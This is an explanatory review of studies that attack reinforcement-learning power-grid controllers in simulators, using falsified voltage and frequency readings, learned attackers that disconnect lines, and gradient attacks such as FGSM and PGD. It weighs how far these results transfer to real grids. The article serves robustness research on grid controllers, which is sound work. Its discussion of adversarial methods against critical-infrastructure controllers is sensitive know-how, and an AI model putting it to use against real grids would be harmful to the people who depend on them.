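# What simulated attacks on reinforcement learning grid controllers show about real power grids

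## Learned grid controllers, simulated attacks and external validity

An electric power grid connects generators to customers through lines, transformers and substations. Its high-voltage transmission network carries power over long distances, and distribution networks lower the voltage and deliver power to homes and businesses. Automatic devices and human operators keep the grid within its physical limits. In recent years, researchers have also trained grid controllers, usually in simulators, by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software learns from the results of its own actions. In simulated attacks, some researchers have made these controllers fail by falsifying the measurements they receive or by disconnecting lines.

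An attack that makes a controller fail in simulation may not have the same effect on a real grid, because every simulator leaves things out. An omission can make the attack look worse than it would be on an operating grid, for instance when the model lacks devices that would have limited the damage. It can also hide damage that a real grid would suffer.

### Control at different speeds

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) describes three conditions that a grid must meet at all times. No line or transformer may carry more current than it can withstand, voltages must stay near their nominal values (between 90% and 110% on a transmission network), and generation must match demand. Frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 hertz in North America, falls when generation is below demand and rises when it is above. A deviation of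 about 2 hertz would probably bring down the whole grid.

Power lines have a current limit because current heats them. The heating rises with the square of the current, so 20% more current means 44% more heating. An overloaded line expands and sags, and may discharge to the ground and drop out of service. Its power then reroutes through the remaining lines and may overload them too. Kelly and colleagues trace the 2003 blackout in North America to a line that sagged this way.

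Protection, the fastest layer of defence, consists of automatic devices that disconnect equipment or demand when a measurement crosses a limit. A high-speed relay does this in less than 50 milliseconds, or three cycles of a 60-hertz grid, according to the encyclopedia article *Electric Power, System Protection, Control, and Monitoring of*. Other relays have a deliberate delay, and some disconnect blocks of customers within fractions of a second or a few seconds when frequency drops too far.

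Frequency control works over seconds to minutes. When a large generator fails, the spinning mass of the remaining machines slows the fall in frequency over roughly the first 12 seconds, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent. Governors, which work like a car's cruise control, raise the output of other generators and stabilise the frequency within about a minute, but they do not return it to its nominal value. Central software and dispatchers do that over the next one to ten minutes.

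Voltage control and congestion control mostly run over minutes, though for voltage this is a rough average across slow and fast devices. *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems*, by Chen, Qu and colleagues, separates devices that utilities adjust hourly or daily, such as tap-changing transformers and capacitor banks, from solar and battery inverters, which respond within seconds. Congestion control keeps line flows under their limits by switching lines, rearranging connections inside substations or changing generator output. Much of it is still done at human speed. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) estimates that operators need a few minutes for familiar events and 15 to 30 minutes for new ones, while instability can develop in seconds or tens of seconds.

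A learned controller that acts every five minutes therefore runs on top of protection systems that act several thousand times faster. Whether one bad action causes an outage depends heavily on how those systems respond.

### Reinforcement learning, with a voltage example

Reinforcement learning describes control as a loop. At each time step the grid is in some state, meaning its full physical condition: every voltage, flow and switch position. The controller receives an observation, which is the data about that state that actually reaches it. It chooses an action, and a reward, a single number, scores the result. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total of future rewards as large as possible:

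maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

A concrete case comes from Fan, Lee and Wang (2021), in *PowerGym*, a simulator of voltage control in distribution networks. The observation lists the voltage at each point of the network, the positions of the capacitors and voltage regulators, and the charge and output of the batteries. The action sets those same devices for the next step. The reward is

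r = −(f_volt + f_ctrl + f_power)

The voltage term f_volt adds up how far the voltage at each point falls outside a band of 5% either side of nominal. Engineers express these voltages in per unit (p.u.), as fractions of the nominal value, so a point at 1.07 p.u. adds 0.02 to the penalty and a point at 1.04 p.u. adds nothing. f_ctrl penalizes device switching and battery wear, and f_power penalizes energy lost in the wires. A lower reward in this simulator can therefore result from voltages outside the band or only from more switching.

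State and observation differ on a real grid, though some papers use the words interchangeably. Chen and colleagues note that the full state may not be observable, so in practice a policy maps the available measurements to an action. The difference matters because an attacker can falsify an observation without changing the state.

### Falsified data, disconnected lines and attacker access

An observation perturbation changes the data a controller receives and affects the physical grid only through the controller's actions. Suppose the far end of a feeder (a distribution line and its branches) is at 1.04 p.u. and a falsified reading puts it at 0.96. A policy that has learned to correct low voltage may raise the regulator. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment* (Gao and Yu, 2022) adapts test networks for voltage control in which one tap step changes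 the regulator's voltage ratio by five eighths of a percent. Four steps up would raise the true voltage to roughly 1.07 p.u., so the controller would push the voltage outside the band while responding correctly to false data.

The changes in published attacks are often much subtler than that. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts early experiments showing that learned policies can be highly sensitive to small changes in their inputs. In a control task the errors compound, because each wrong action alters the situation in which the policy must act next. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tests congestion management with three sources of altered inputs. One makes random changes, which represent faults in the utility's data collection or in its state estimator (software that reconciles the measurements). The other two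 represent deliberate manipulation. One of these estimates at every step which change would most weaken the policy's preference for its best action, and the other learns by reinforcement when and how to attack. Comparing the random changes with the deliberate ones gives an idea of how much more harm an attacker could do than ordinary faults.

A physical disturbance changes the grid itself, most often by disconnecting a line. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmark tasks for learned controllers, simulates unforeseen events such as bad weather with an "opponent" that disconnects a line at random. The controller cannot reconnect the line for several steps. It still receives accurate observations, so a collapse after such an event may be due more to the weakness of the grid than to the policy.

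Papers also differ in how much the attacker knows about the policy. With white-box access, the attacker knows the policy's internals, including the weights of its neural network, and can calculate which small change to the input will shift the action most. With black-box access, the attacker can only observe the policy's inputs and outputs, and has to find a harmful change by trial and error or by training an attacking policy.

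*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) uses white-box attacks. They follow the gradient of a loss function, the direction in which the policy's output changes fastest, and keep the change to each input below a cap. The paper lists caps of 0.0125 and 0.1. How large a change these allow depends on how the inputs are scaled; for a voltage in per unit, 0.1 would be twice the permitted deviation. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attacks built for one learning algorithm often work on policies trained with another, so an attacker without access to the target policy might prepare on a substitute.

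### The simulators

Nearly all the experiments discussed below use a handful of open simulators. These are built around a power flow calculation, which works out steady voltages and line flows from generation, demand and network data. A quasi-static simulation solves one power flow after another without modelling what happens between them. Many of the networks are IEEE test cases, standard example grids that researchers share because utilities keep their network layouts confidential. The number in a name such as "IEEE 33-bus" is the number of buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet.

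Grid2Op simulates congestion control on transmission networks, usually in five-minute steps. RTE, the French transmission operator, designed it, and it has mainly been used to run the "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) competitions. Entrants submit a controller that must keep a simulated grid running for as long as possible. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes the 2020 competition, which had one track for robustness and one for adaptability. In that competition, the simulator handled voltage and the balance of generation and demand, while the controller managed line flows. The later RL2Grid tasks run for a simulated month on networks of 14, 36 or 118 substations.

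PowerGym covers voltage control on distribution networks. By default, its controller acts once an hour for a day. The networks are IEEE feeders with 13, 34 and 123 buses and one with 8,500 nodes. OpenDSS, an open-source program from the Electric Power Research Institute, solves the power flow.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents MAPDN, a benchmark that also concerns voltage but splits the job among many controllers. Each solar inverter has its own policy, which receives measurements only from the inverter's region. There are 6 of these controllers on a 33-bus network, 22 on a 141-bus network and 38 on a 322-bus network, all acting every three minutes. The simulation uses Portuguese consumption records and Belgian solar data. The benchmark measures power loss and the share of time steps in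 which every voltage stays within 5% of nominal.

### External validity and the four claims

How far a result found in a simulator holds on an operating grid is a question of external validity. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley's 1963 guide to experiments in education, distinguishes internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment) from external validity (how far the effect generalises, and to which "populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables").

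Campbell and Stanley's list applies quite well to attack studies. The population is the set of controllers and networks, the setting is a simulator or a control room, the treatment is the attack, and the measurement is the score that declares a failure. A study can have strong internal validity, with the same policy run on the same scenarios with and without the attack, and still have weak external validity on all four. Campbell and Stanley add that features that strengthen one kind of validity may weaken the other, and that the question of external validity is never completely answerable.

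Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, explain why with the example of a forest fire. A dropped match starts one only in the presence of oxygen, dry leaves and enough time to catch. A falsified measurement is like the match. To conclude from a simulation that a real grid is in danger, one has to accept four claims about the rest of the conditions:

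1. False data or a disturbance can mislead the policy into a bad action.
2. That action harms the grid.
3. An attacker could do this outside the simulator.
4. A comparable controller is in service.

An attack can mislead a policy without harming the grid. Suppose a false reading leads a policy to raise a regulator by two steps when the true voltage is 1.00 p.u. The voltage rises to about 1.01, well inside the band, and the reward falls slightly because of the switching penalty. Wang and colleagues chose voltage control as a test problem partly because it tolerates errors and the consequences of failure are less severe. This offers only limited reassurance, since a simulation with hourly steps could not show a collapse that takes ten seconds.

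An attack can also cause harm without deceiving the controller. When an opponent in Grid2Op disconnects a line and the overloads spread, the policy may have received accurate data and chosen the best action available. Learned controllers also fail without an attacker. On their 322-bus network in winter, Wang and colleagues found that the learned controller acted in the opposite direction from what was needed, which increased both losses and voltage deviations. Bad behaviour under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the same policy behaves when it isn't attacked.

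The claim about the attacker is independent of the claims about the policy and the grid. A white-box experiment may give the attacker the policy network's weights and the ability to alter every measurement at once. Its result can be sound for the simulated policy and grid even if no real intruder could get those weights or that access. Conversely, someone might gain real control over a utility's measurements and find that the policy, hardened in training, barely reacts.

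According to its documentation, Grid2Op is a research testbed that has not been tested in production, and human operators are expected to stay in command of at least some tasks. Similar controllers could still be in service elsewhere, but the similarity may be limited. Gao and Yu point out that most utilities lack accurate figures for their own distribution lines, so a controller for a real feeder may have to learn from operating records instead of a detailed simulator. It also matters whether such a controller would run in closed loop, carrying out its actions automatically, or in advisory mode, leaving the decision to a person.

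All four claims have to be true of the same controller, grid and attack. An experiment that misleads solar inverters in MAPDN, a real intrusion into a transmission control room and a utility's trial of a learned congestion adviser would each support one claim, but together they would still not demonstrate a threat to any particular grid.

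## Separate damage to the controller from damage to the grid

Most attack studies give a controller's score before and after the attack. The drop may overstate how fragile the controller is, because part of it may come from the loss of an important line. False measurements might also mislead a conventional controller.

A utility can avoid a weakness in the learned policy by keeping the controller it already has, but a weakness in the grid or the measurements remains whether or not the utility uses reinforcement learning.

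### Disconnected lines

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked controllers that had done well in the L2RPN competitions. Their attacker is another reinforcement learning policy. It observes the state of the grid and disconnects one line at a time, but leaves the controller's measurements accurate. Its reward is the negative of the controller's, so it learns which disconnections do the most harm. It can act once every 50 steps, about four hours of simulated time, and only on about a sixth of the lines.

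For comparison, Pan and colleagues also ran an attacker that picks lines at random. They tested the KAIST-agent, which won one of the 2020 competitions, against both attackers on the 14-bus network and on a larger network with 36 substations and 59 lines, taken from the IEEE 118-bus test case. They tested the PARL-agent, which won another 2020 competition, against both attackers on a second network from the same test case. A scenario lasts at most 864 steps, or three days.

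| Controller and network | Steps survived, no attack | Random disconnections | Learned attacker | Random loss as a share of learned loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST-agent, 14-bus | 813 | 343 | 160 | 72% |
| KAIST-agent, larger network | 738 | 55 | 35 | 97% |
| PARL-agent, larger network | 864 | 104 | 7 | 89% |

The last column compares the steps lost under each attack. On its larger network, the KAIST-agent lost 683 steps to random disconnections (738 − 55) and 703 to the learned attacker (738 − 35). By this measure, random disconnections did 97% as much damage as the learned attacker without using any knowledge of the policy.

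Survival can't fall below zero, so a learned attacker can add little to this measure when random disconnections have already removed most of the survival time. Its effect on the PARL-agent looks larger as a ratio. Random disconnections cut that agent's survival by a factor of 8, from three days to less than nine hours, and the learned attacker cut it by a further factor of 15, to 35 minutes, so the choice of line clearly mattered. For the KAIST-agent on the larger network, the further factor was only 1.6, and even that figure is uncertain. In another set of runs, the agent survived 65 steps under random disconnections, 46 under the learned attacker, and 44 under a simple rule that favours lines carrying more power.

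Even when the damage depends on which line is attacked, the cause may be the grid rather than the controller. Pan and colleagues trained an attacker against the KAIST-agent and cut its survival from 790 steps to 18. They then used the same attacker on two other controllers. The Nanyang-agent, which placed third in the same competition, went from 451 steps to 98, and a baseline controller trained with a different algorithm went from 128 to 27. Pan and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned which lines are critical, not just quirks of one policy. This seems right, because a line whose loss hurts three different controllers is probably important whichever controller is running. However, an attacker trained against the weak baseline transferred poorly, and the KAIST-agent still survived 444 steps against it.

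How long the grid keeps running under attack also depends on the controller's policy. Pan and colleagues used adversarial training, in which they trained the KAIST-agent further while their learned attacker disconnected lines. On the same network, its survival rose from 65 steps to 308 under random disconnections and from 46 to 333 under the learned attacker. When there was no attack, the retrained agent completed every scenario, which the original had not. In one example, both versions lost the line between substations 9 and 10. One step later, the original agent had let another line overload. After six steps the overloads had spread, and a blackout soon followed. The retrained agent distributed the power better and kept the grid running.

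So a better policy could have avoided a good part of the original losses, including those from random disconnections. But even the retrained controller lost more than 60% of its steps under attack. This may be the limit of what any controller could do on that network, or the policy may still have a weakness. Pan and colleagues' results can't show which, because they did not run a conventional controller against their attackers. The KAIST-agent scored −68 under random disconnections, on a scale where taking no action on an undisturbed grid scores 0, but they give no score for taking no action under the same disconnections.

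The choice of which lines an attacker can cut also affects how to interpret the results. Pan and colleagues found that losing some lines caused an immediate blackout, and they removed those lines from the attacker's options. This was sensible, because an attack that leaves the controller no time to respond can't test it. But removing those lines also makes the attack look milder than one that could cut any line.

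But a network that blacks out when it loses one such line does not meet the security standard for real grids. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the transmission operator TenneT, explain that operators must keep flows, voltages and frequency within limits even after the loss of any single element. Engineers call this N-1 security.

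Pan and colleagues' simulations are good evidence that the policies they tested cope badly with outages on the simulated networks, but weak evidence about how often a real grid would collapse. With random disconnections at most once every four hours, the KAIST-agent's larger network collapsed after about four and a half hours on average. Real grids lose lines to storms, faults and maintenance all the time, and would hardly ever stay on if they behaved like this. Pan and colleagues consider it "reasonable to expect" that their results will hold in the real world, because their networks approach the size of real ones and researchers are finding ways to scale up reinforcement learning. But networks of similar size can differ in other ways that affect whether the results carry over.

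### Falsified voltage readings

Since false readings can do harm only through the controller, attacks on measurements come closer to testing the policy itself.

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang trained a controller for PowerGym's 123-bus feeder, to which they added 20 solar systems. They then falsified its voltage readings with two gradient-based attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the readings once, in the direction that pushes the policy towards the action it rates worst. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 20 smaller steps of 0.0125 and recalculates the direction each time. Both attacks cap the change at 0.1.

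The test covered 50 simulated days of hourly decisions. Without an attack, the controller left 650 voltages outside the 5% band, or about one every two hours. FGSM raised the total to 3,000 and PGD to 5,437, or about four and a half an hour. The average daily reward fell from −7.11 to −23.34 under FGSM and to −19.96 under PGD, so FGSM reduced the reward more even though PGD caused more violations.

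Chung and Zhang attribute this to how the attacks work. FGSM pushed 92% of the altered readings to the cap and PGD only 44%, but PGD was about twice as effective at steering the policy towards actions with a low estimated value. That accounts for the extra violations under PGD but not for the lower reward under FGSM.

PowerGym's reward, however, also depends on switching, losses and the size of each deviation, while the tally counts all violations equally. FGSM may have caused fewer but larger deviations, or it may just have caused more switching. Chung and Zhang don't break the reward down, so it is hard to tell which happened. The difference matters a lot for the grid because large deviations can damage customers' equipment, while extra switching mostly wears out the utility's equipment.

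The policy they attacked was also rather weak. It learned more slowly than two others that Chung and Zhang trained on falsified readings, and it finished training with the lowest reward. On clean data it scored −7.11, against −6.88 for the policy trained with FGSM and −6.73 for the one trained with PGD. The PGD-trained policy had no violations under either attack, while the original policy had 650 without any attack.

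Another policy kept every voltage on the same feeder within the band while under attack, so the feeder and its devices were capable of it, and the 5,437 violations were mostly due to the original policy. The comparison doesn't show whether learned controllers in general share this weakness. Chung and Zhang assume that conventional voltage control is also vulnerable to cyberattacks, but they don't test a conventional controller against FGSM or PGD.

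### Falsified readings in congestion control

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos altered the inputs of a congestion controller on Grid2Op's 14-bus network. They averaged their results over 35 episodes, each lasting up to four weeks (8,064 steps).

Their random errors show how an attack can affect a controller without doing much to the grid. In this test, one reading at a time went wrong, for half an hour on average. With a 20% chance of a new error at each step, the grid survived for about 95% as long as it did without errors. But the reward per action was much lower, because the controller acted more often to achieve the same result. On a real grid, this would mean extra switching, and perhaps operators losing trust in the controller, well before it caused a blackout.

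The gradient-based attack altered every reading at every step by up to 10%, but total reward and survival stayed above 90% of their normal values. It changed fewer than two of the controller's actions per thousand steps, and the new actions were fairly similar to the originals. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning changed about 53 actions per thousand steps and cut total reward, survival and reward per action to below 30% of normal.

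The learned attacker chooses when to act, but good timing may not fully explain the difference in results, because the two attacks also differ in how they may change the data. Both can change readings by up to 10%, but the learned attacker can also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. Those values are much further from the truth, and a utility would probably find them easier to catch.

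Zeros alone are unlikely to explain the result, because a fifth of the random errors also set a reading to zero, and those errors did little harm at moderate rates. The cause may be the very large numbers, the combination of several false readings, or the timing after all. Finding out would require rerunning the learned attacker with the 10% cap on everything it does.

A changed action also does not always cause a lasting problem. In one episode under the learned attack, the grid moved far from its unattacked state and returned to it about 20 steps later, while a smaller deviation took some 200 steps to correct. Tjhay and colleagues see the controller as an assistant whose recommendations a dispatcher can reject, but their simulation carries out every action, so the survival figures do not show how much harm a dispatcher might have prevented.

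Their gradient attack builds on the method in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021), which reported much worse results for congestion control. In that earlier test, changes of about 5% to the inputs cut the controller's reward by 79% and its average survival from 18 steps to 5. But even without an attack, the controller lost the grid after an average of only 90 minutes of simulated time, while the KAIST-agent survived 738 steps in a comparable task. The behaviour of such a weak controller under attack reveals little about better ones.

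### Falsified readings in frequency control

Frequency control leaves less time to notice a bad action. In *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026) simulated the IEEE 39-bus network in 0.1-second steps. They divided it into three areas and replaced the central software that restores frequency in each area with a learned controller. Then they added random noise to one area's readings of its frequency and of the power it exchanges with its neighbours.

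Control in that area deteriorated severely, and the disturbance also affected the other two areas. The disturbance lasted several seconds longer than the attack because the controller's inputs include a running total of past errors, which the false readings had distorted. Dini and colleagues present these results only as graphs. After they retrained the controllers with perturbed inputs for 100 episodes, frequency deviations stayed within acceptable bounds even with noise in all three areas.

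To explain the vulnerability, they use an approximation for small changes:

Δa ≈ J δ

Here δ is the change to the controller's inputs, Δa is the resulting change in its action, and the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each output to each input. They argue that these sensitivities can be very large in a deep neural network, so a small falsification may have a large effect.

A conventional controller has sensitivities too. In frequency control it responds to the area control error, which for each area is

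ACE = ΔP + βΔf

where ΔP is the deviation in the power exchanged with neighbouring areas, Δf is the deviation in frequency, and β is a fixed weight. Noise in the frequency reading therefore enters the conventional controller's calculation multiplied by β, and then by whatever gain the controller applies. If the controller keeps a running total of the error, as many do, the effect will also outlast the attack. A learned controller is a special risk only if it amplifies false readings more than a conventional one would. Dini and colleagues neither report the sensitivities of their policies nor test a conventional controller with the same noise.

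Frequency control usually relies on a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which reacts to the present error, its running total and its rate of change. In *Black-box adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning-based proportional-integral-derivative controllers*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attack a hybrid in which reinforcement learning adjusts the PID controller's settings. A simple check would be to freeze those settings at sensible values, repeat the attack and see how much of the damage remains.

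### A four-way comparison

To isolate a weakness of learning, one needs four scores from the same grid and scenarios: a learned controller with and without the attack, and a conventional controller with and without the same attack. If higher scores are better, the additional damage due to learning is

(L₀ − L₁) − (C₀ − C₁)

where L₀ and L₁ are the learned controller's scores without and with the attack, and C₀ and C₁ are the conventional controller's. A positive number means that the attack cost the learned controller more.

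All four scores are necessary. Without L₀, one might blame the attack for failures that the policy already had. Without C₁, one can't tell whether the attack would have hurt any controller, not just the learned one. Without C₀, one might think a conventional controller is robust when it performed too poorly before the attack to lose much.

The scores under attack also matter in themselves, because a controller that ignores its measurements is immune to false ones, but nobody would want to use it. The attack also has to suit both controllers equally well. If an attacker is trained against the learned policy and then used on the conventional controller, the comparison will exaggerate the learned policy's weakness.

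Few studies provide all four scores. The table gives one result from each of the main ones.

| Study | Attack or disturbance | Learned controller, without → with | Conventional controller, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Learned attacker disconnects lines | 738 → 35 steps | None |
| Chung and Zhang | False voltage readings (PGD) | 650 → 5,437 violations | None |
| Tjhay and colleagues | False readings from a learned attacker | 100% → below 30% of normal survival | None |
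| Dini and colleagues | Noise in frequency and power readings | Graphs only | None |
| de Mol and colleagues | Random line outages | 6,744 → 517 steps | 7,717 → 622 steps |
| Chen and colleagues | False readings in voltage control | Reward −1.42 → −8.21 | Reward −1.41 → −2.44 |

The MAPDN benchmark of Wang and colleagues compares learned voltage control with traditional methods when there is no attack, which gives another two of the four scores. Testing both kinds of control with false measurements would give the rest.

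### Line outages: little sign of a weakness specific to learning

de Mol and colleagues did not set out to study attacks, but their experiment comes close to the missing half of Pan and colleagues' work. On the 14-bus network in Grid2Op, an opponent disconnects one of four lines at random for four hours at a time. The conventional controller is a greedy search. Whenever a line approaches its limit, it simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load.

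Outages cut the survival of both a standard learned controller and the greedy search by 92%. The greedy search lost 7,094 steps, and the learned controller lost 6,228. De Mol and colleagues also tested a controller in which several learned policies propose actions for different parts of the grid and another learned policy chooses among them. It survived 1,122 steps with outages, nearly twice as long as the greedy search. On a 5-bus network, the standard learned controller completed every scenario despite the outages, while the greedy search lost about 18% of its steps.

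The 14-bus results vary a lot between scenarios, with standard deviations nearly as large as the averages, so the ranking of the controllers is less certain than the general collapse. De Mol and colleagues also trained their learned controllers separately for each condition, so the figure of 517 steps comes from a policy trained with outages. The experiment shows that outages make this network hard to run for both kinds of controller, but it can't show how a policy trained without outages would perform during its first one. Unlike Pan and colleagues' attacker, the opponent doesn't search for the policy's weak points.

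The result of such a comparison also depends on how good the conventional controller is. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) added two rules to a rule-based controller from the 2020 competition's robustness track. One checked whether an action would leave the grid able to withstand the loss of a line, and the other returned the grid to its original layout when conditions were calm. The controller's performance rose by 27%, to about the level of the learned controller. If the learned controller had been compared only with the original version, learning would have appeared to give an advantage that two sensible rules could largely remove.

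Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*, found that the greedy search and learned controllers both performed well on the 14-bus network without outages, but the greedy search took much longer to choose its actions.

### False readings: evidence in both directions

The best evidence that learning makes a controller more vulnerable to falsified measurements comes from the voltage experiments of Chen and colleagues. They compared two learned controllers with model predictive control, a conventional method that uses a model of the grid to plan ahead. On the 39-bus network, one learned controller and the conventional one had nearly the same reward before the attack, −1.42 and −1.41. The attack changed the inputs by about 5%, in a way designed to distort the controller's actions as much as possible. The learned controller's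 reward fell by 6.79 points and the conventional controller's by 1.03, so learning accounted for 5.76 points of the damage. The other learned controller's reward fell even further, from −2.91 to −15.44.

The contrast was even sharper on a 6-bus network. The conventional controller's reward fell only from −0.67 to −0.73, while the learned controllers' rewards fell from −0.31 to −3.06 and from −0.13 to −5.91. A further attack on this network gave some evidence of harm to the grid as well. False readings led a learned controller to charge a battery at peak demand, and a line was overloaded for more than 8 of 24 hours.

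Chen and colleagues also tried to push a particular line towards its limit on both networks. The conventional controller kept a larger margin than the learned ones. This result is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't report the margins without an attack, and the conventional controller's margin may have been larger then too.

The exact numbers deserve some caution. The conventional controller had a simplified but essentially correct model of the grid, which the attacker could not falsify. A utility with poor records of its own network would not have that advantage. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they designed new false readings for the conventional controller. If they reused those designed for the learned controllers, the comparison was unfair. The averages are also noisy. On the 39-bus network, one learned controller scored better with random noise than with clean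 data. Still, the gap between the two kinds of controller is large and appears on both networks, so it is probably not entirely an artefact.

Shereen, Kazari and Dán, in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, reached the opposite conclusion, that learned controllers were more resilient than conventional ones. They simulated a microgrid, a small network that can run on its own, with four generators. They compared giving each generator a learned voltage controller with a conventional design in which neighbouring generators exchange measurements. In both cases a conventional controller handled frequency. The attacker used reinforcement learning to learn how to falsify voltage and frequency readings so that voltages would stray as far as possible from nominal. Attacks had less impact on the learned controllers, and effective attacks on them were harder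 to compute.

The design of the conventional controller may explain part of this. It keeps adjusting each generator's voltage setting according to the difference between that generator's readings and its neighbours', so a persistent false reading at one generator can keep shifting the settings of the others. Each learned controller used only the latest two voltage and frequency readings from its own generator and chose a new setting at every step. The conventional controller might have done better if it hadn't used neighbours' readings, and the learned controllers might have done worse if they had shared theirs.

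The conventional controllers in the two studies differ at least as much as the learned ones. The one in Chen and colleagues' study planned with a reliable model of the grid, while the one in Shereen and colleagues' study depended on readings from neighbouring generators that an attacker could falsify. If a utility uses a controller like the second, replacing it with a learned one might even reduce the risk from false data.

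## Check the simulated grid: test networks, time steps and missing dynamics

Comparing a learned controller with a conventional one on the same simulated grid cancels some of the simulation's error, because its flaws affect both. Estimates of the total damage from an attack don't have this advantage, and they depend on how much current the simulated lines can carry, how heavily customers load them, and what happens in the seconds after something fails. Most published attacks use networks that engineers drew up decades ago for other purposes, and simulators that calculate a steady state every few minutes or once an hour.

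### Where the test networks came from

Pan, Tjhay, de Mol and their colleagues all ran experiments on the IEEE 14-bus network, which represents part of the American Electric Power system in the Midwest as it was in February 1962. In *14 Bus Power Flow Test Case*, Christie (1999) describes typing in the data from a much-photocopied paper version. The case has no line limits. Compared with grids of the 1990s, it has low voltages and too much equipment for controlling them.

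The 118-bus network, the source of the larger Grid2Op networks, dates from December 1962. Christie (1993), in *118 Bus Power Flow Test Case*, warns that the line limits are "made up" and that the voltage levels look like a bad guess. ICSEG's *IEEE 118-Bus System* lists 54 machines that support the voltage at the 118 buses: 19 generators and 35 synchronous condensers, which spin without generating power.

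Line limits matter a great deal for congestion control. Suppose a line normally carries 80 MW and picks up another 30 MW when its neighbour trips. With a limit of 100 MW it is overloaded and may trip too, but with a limit of 120 MW it stays within its limit. The 14-bus case came without limits, so whoever adapted it for congestion control had to choose them. Tight limits would exaggerate the harm from a disconnected line and generous ones would hide it. Repeating the attack with higher and lower limits would show how much the result depends on that choice.

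The surplus of voltage equipment more clearly makes attacks look milder, because it gives the simulated grid reserves that a real one may not have. It can also make the control task too easy. Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, reproduced an earlier experiment on the 14-bus network in which a learned controller chose among 3,125 combinations of generator voltage settings. Three generators start above 1.05 p.u., so every episode begins with voltages that are too high. With all lines in service, the loads never pushed any voltage below about 1.01 p.u. The controller fixed all 5,000 test cases but used only two of the combinations.

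False readings are unlikely to affect a controller that responds to almost everything in the same way, so if they did little harm in a test like this, it might only mean that the controller hardly needed its readings. Thayer and Overbye's controller did worse when one line was out of service at the start, succeeding in 83.8% of cases and sometimes repeating the same failed action until the episode ended. They then built a harder version with more varied loads, random generator settings and one line or transformer missing in every episode.

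The 123-bus feeder that Chung and Zhang attacked is one of the first test feeders from an IEEE working group. *Analytic Considerations and Design Basis for the IEEE Distribution Test Feeders* (Schneider, Mather and colleagues, 2017) explains that the group published these feeders in 1991 to test new power flow algorithms and did not intend them to match the size or complexity of real feeders. Customers on these early feeders connect directly to the medium-voltage lines, so the model leaves out the further drop in voltage between the street transformer and the house. An attack that lowers the voltage would therefore be somewhat worse for real customers than in the simulation, and one that raises it would be somewhat milder.

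In 2010 the group released the 8,500-node feeder because so many researchers were treating the small ones as full-size. It has 170 km of lines and includes the low-voltage wiring, but users have to supply their own load profiles and control settings. Schneider and colleagues still recommend both the 123-bus and the 8,500-node feeder for testing controllers that respond to conditions at several points, so Chung and Zhang's choice was reasonable. However, their count of 5,437 violations applies to that test feeder, not to a typical one.

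MAPDN's networks are also adaptations. According to the online list *Datasets for Power System Research*, the data for the 141-bus network come from a 2008 paper on where to install capacitors and how large to make them.

### Synthetic grids and borrowed loads

Researchers use old networks because few others are available. Coffrin, Gordon and Scott (2014) set out in *NESTA* to document all the publicly available data on AC transmission systems, and as far as they knew in 2016, that single report covered all of it.

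The main alternative is a synthetic grid. Researchers invent its substations and lines, then check whether its structure, such as how many lines meet at a substation, resembles that of real grids. The 200-bus Illinois grid and the 2,000-bus Texas grid are both synthetic. Even Texas A&M University's *IEEE 14-Bus System* page, in the repository that distributes both grids, carries a notice that the data are synthetic and do not represent any actual grid.

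A good synthetic grid may be realistic on average, so it can help show whether a type of attack tends to get worse as networks grow. But its particular weak points are invented, so a critical line that an attacker finds in the synthetic Texas grid is no evidence of which lines are critical in the real one.

The loads usually come from yet another place. Gao and Yu used half-hourly smart meter readings from London to set the timing of demand in their versions of the IEEE feeders, which are American. For each load on the 13- and 123-bus feeders, they added up five customers' readings, divided by the average to get a pattern over time, and multiplied the feeder's original load by that pattern. On the 8,500-node feeder, each load follows a single London customer.

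Wang and colleagues based MAPDN's loads on three years of records from 232 Portuguese consumers. They interpolated these records and the Belgian solar data to three-minute steps, but interpolation can't restore fluctuations that the original readings missed. All solar systems in the same control region also follow the same profile, although a passing cloud may cover one roof and not the next. Smooth data make voltage control easier, so tests that use them probably understate how much trouble a misled controller would have on a partly cloudy day.

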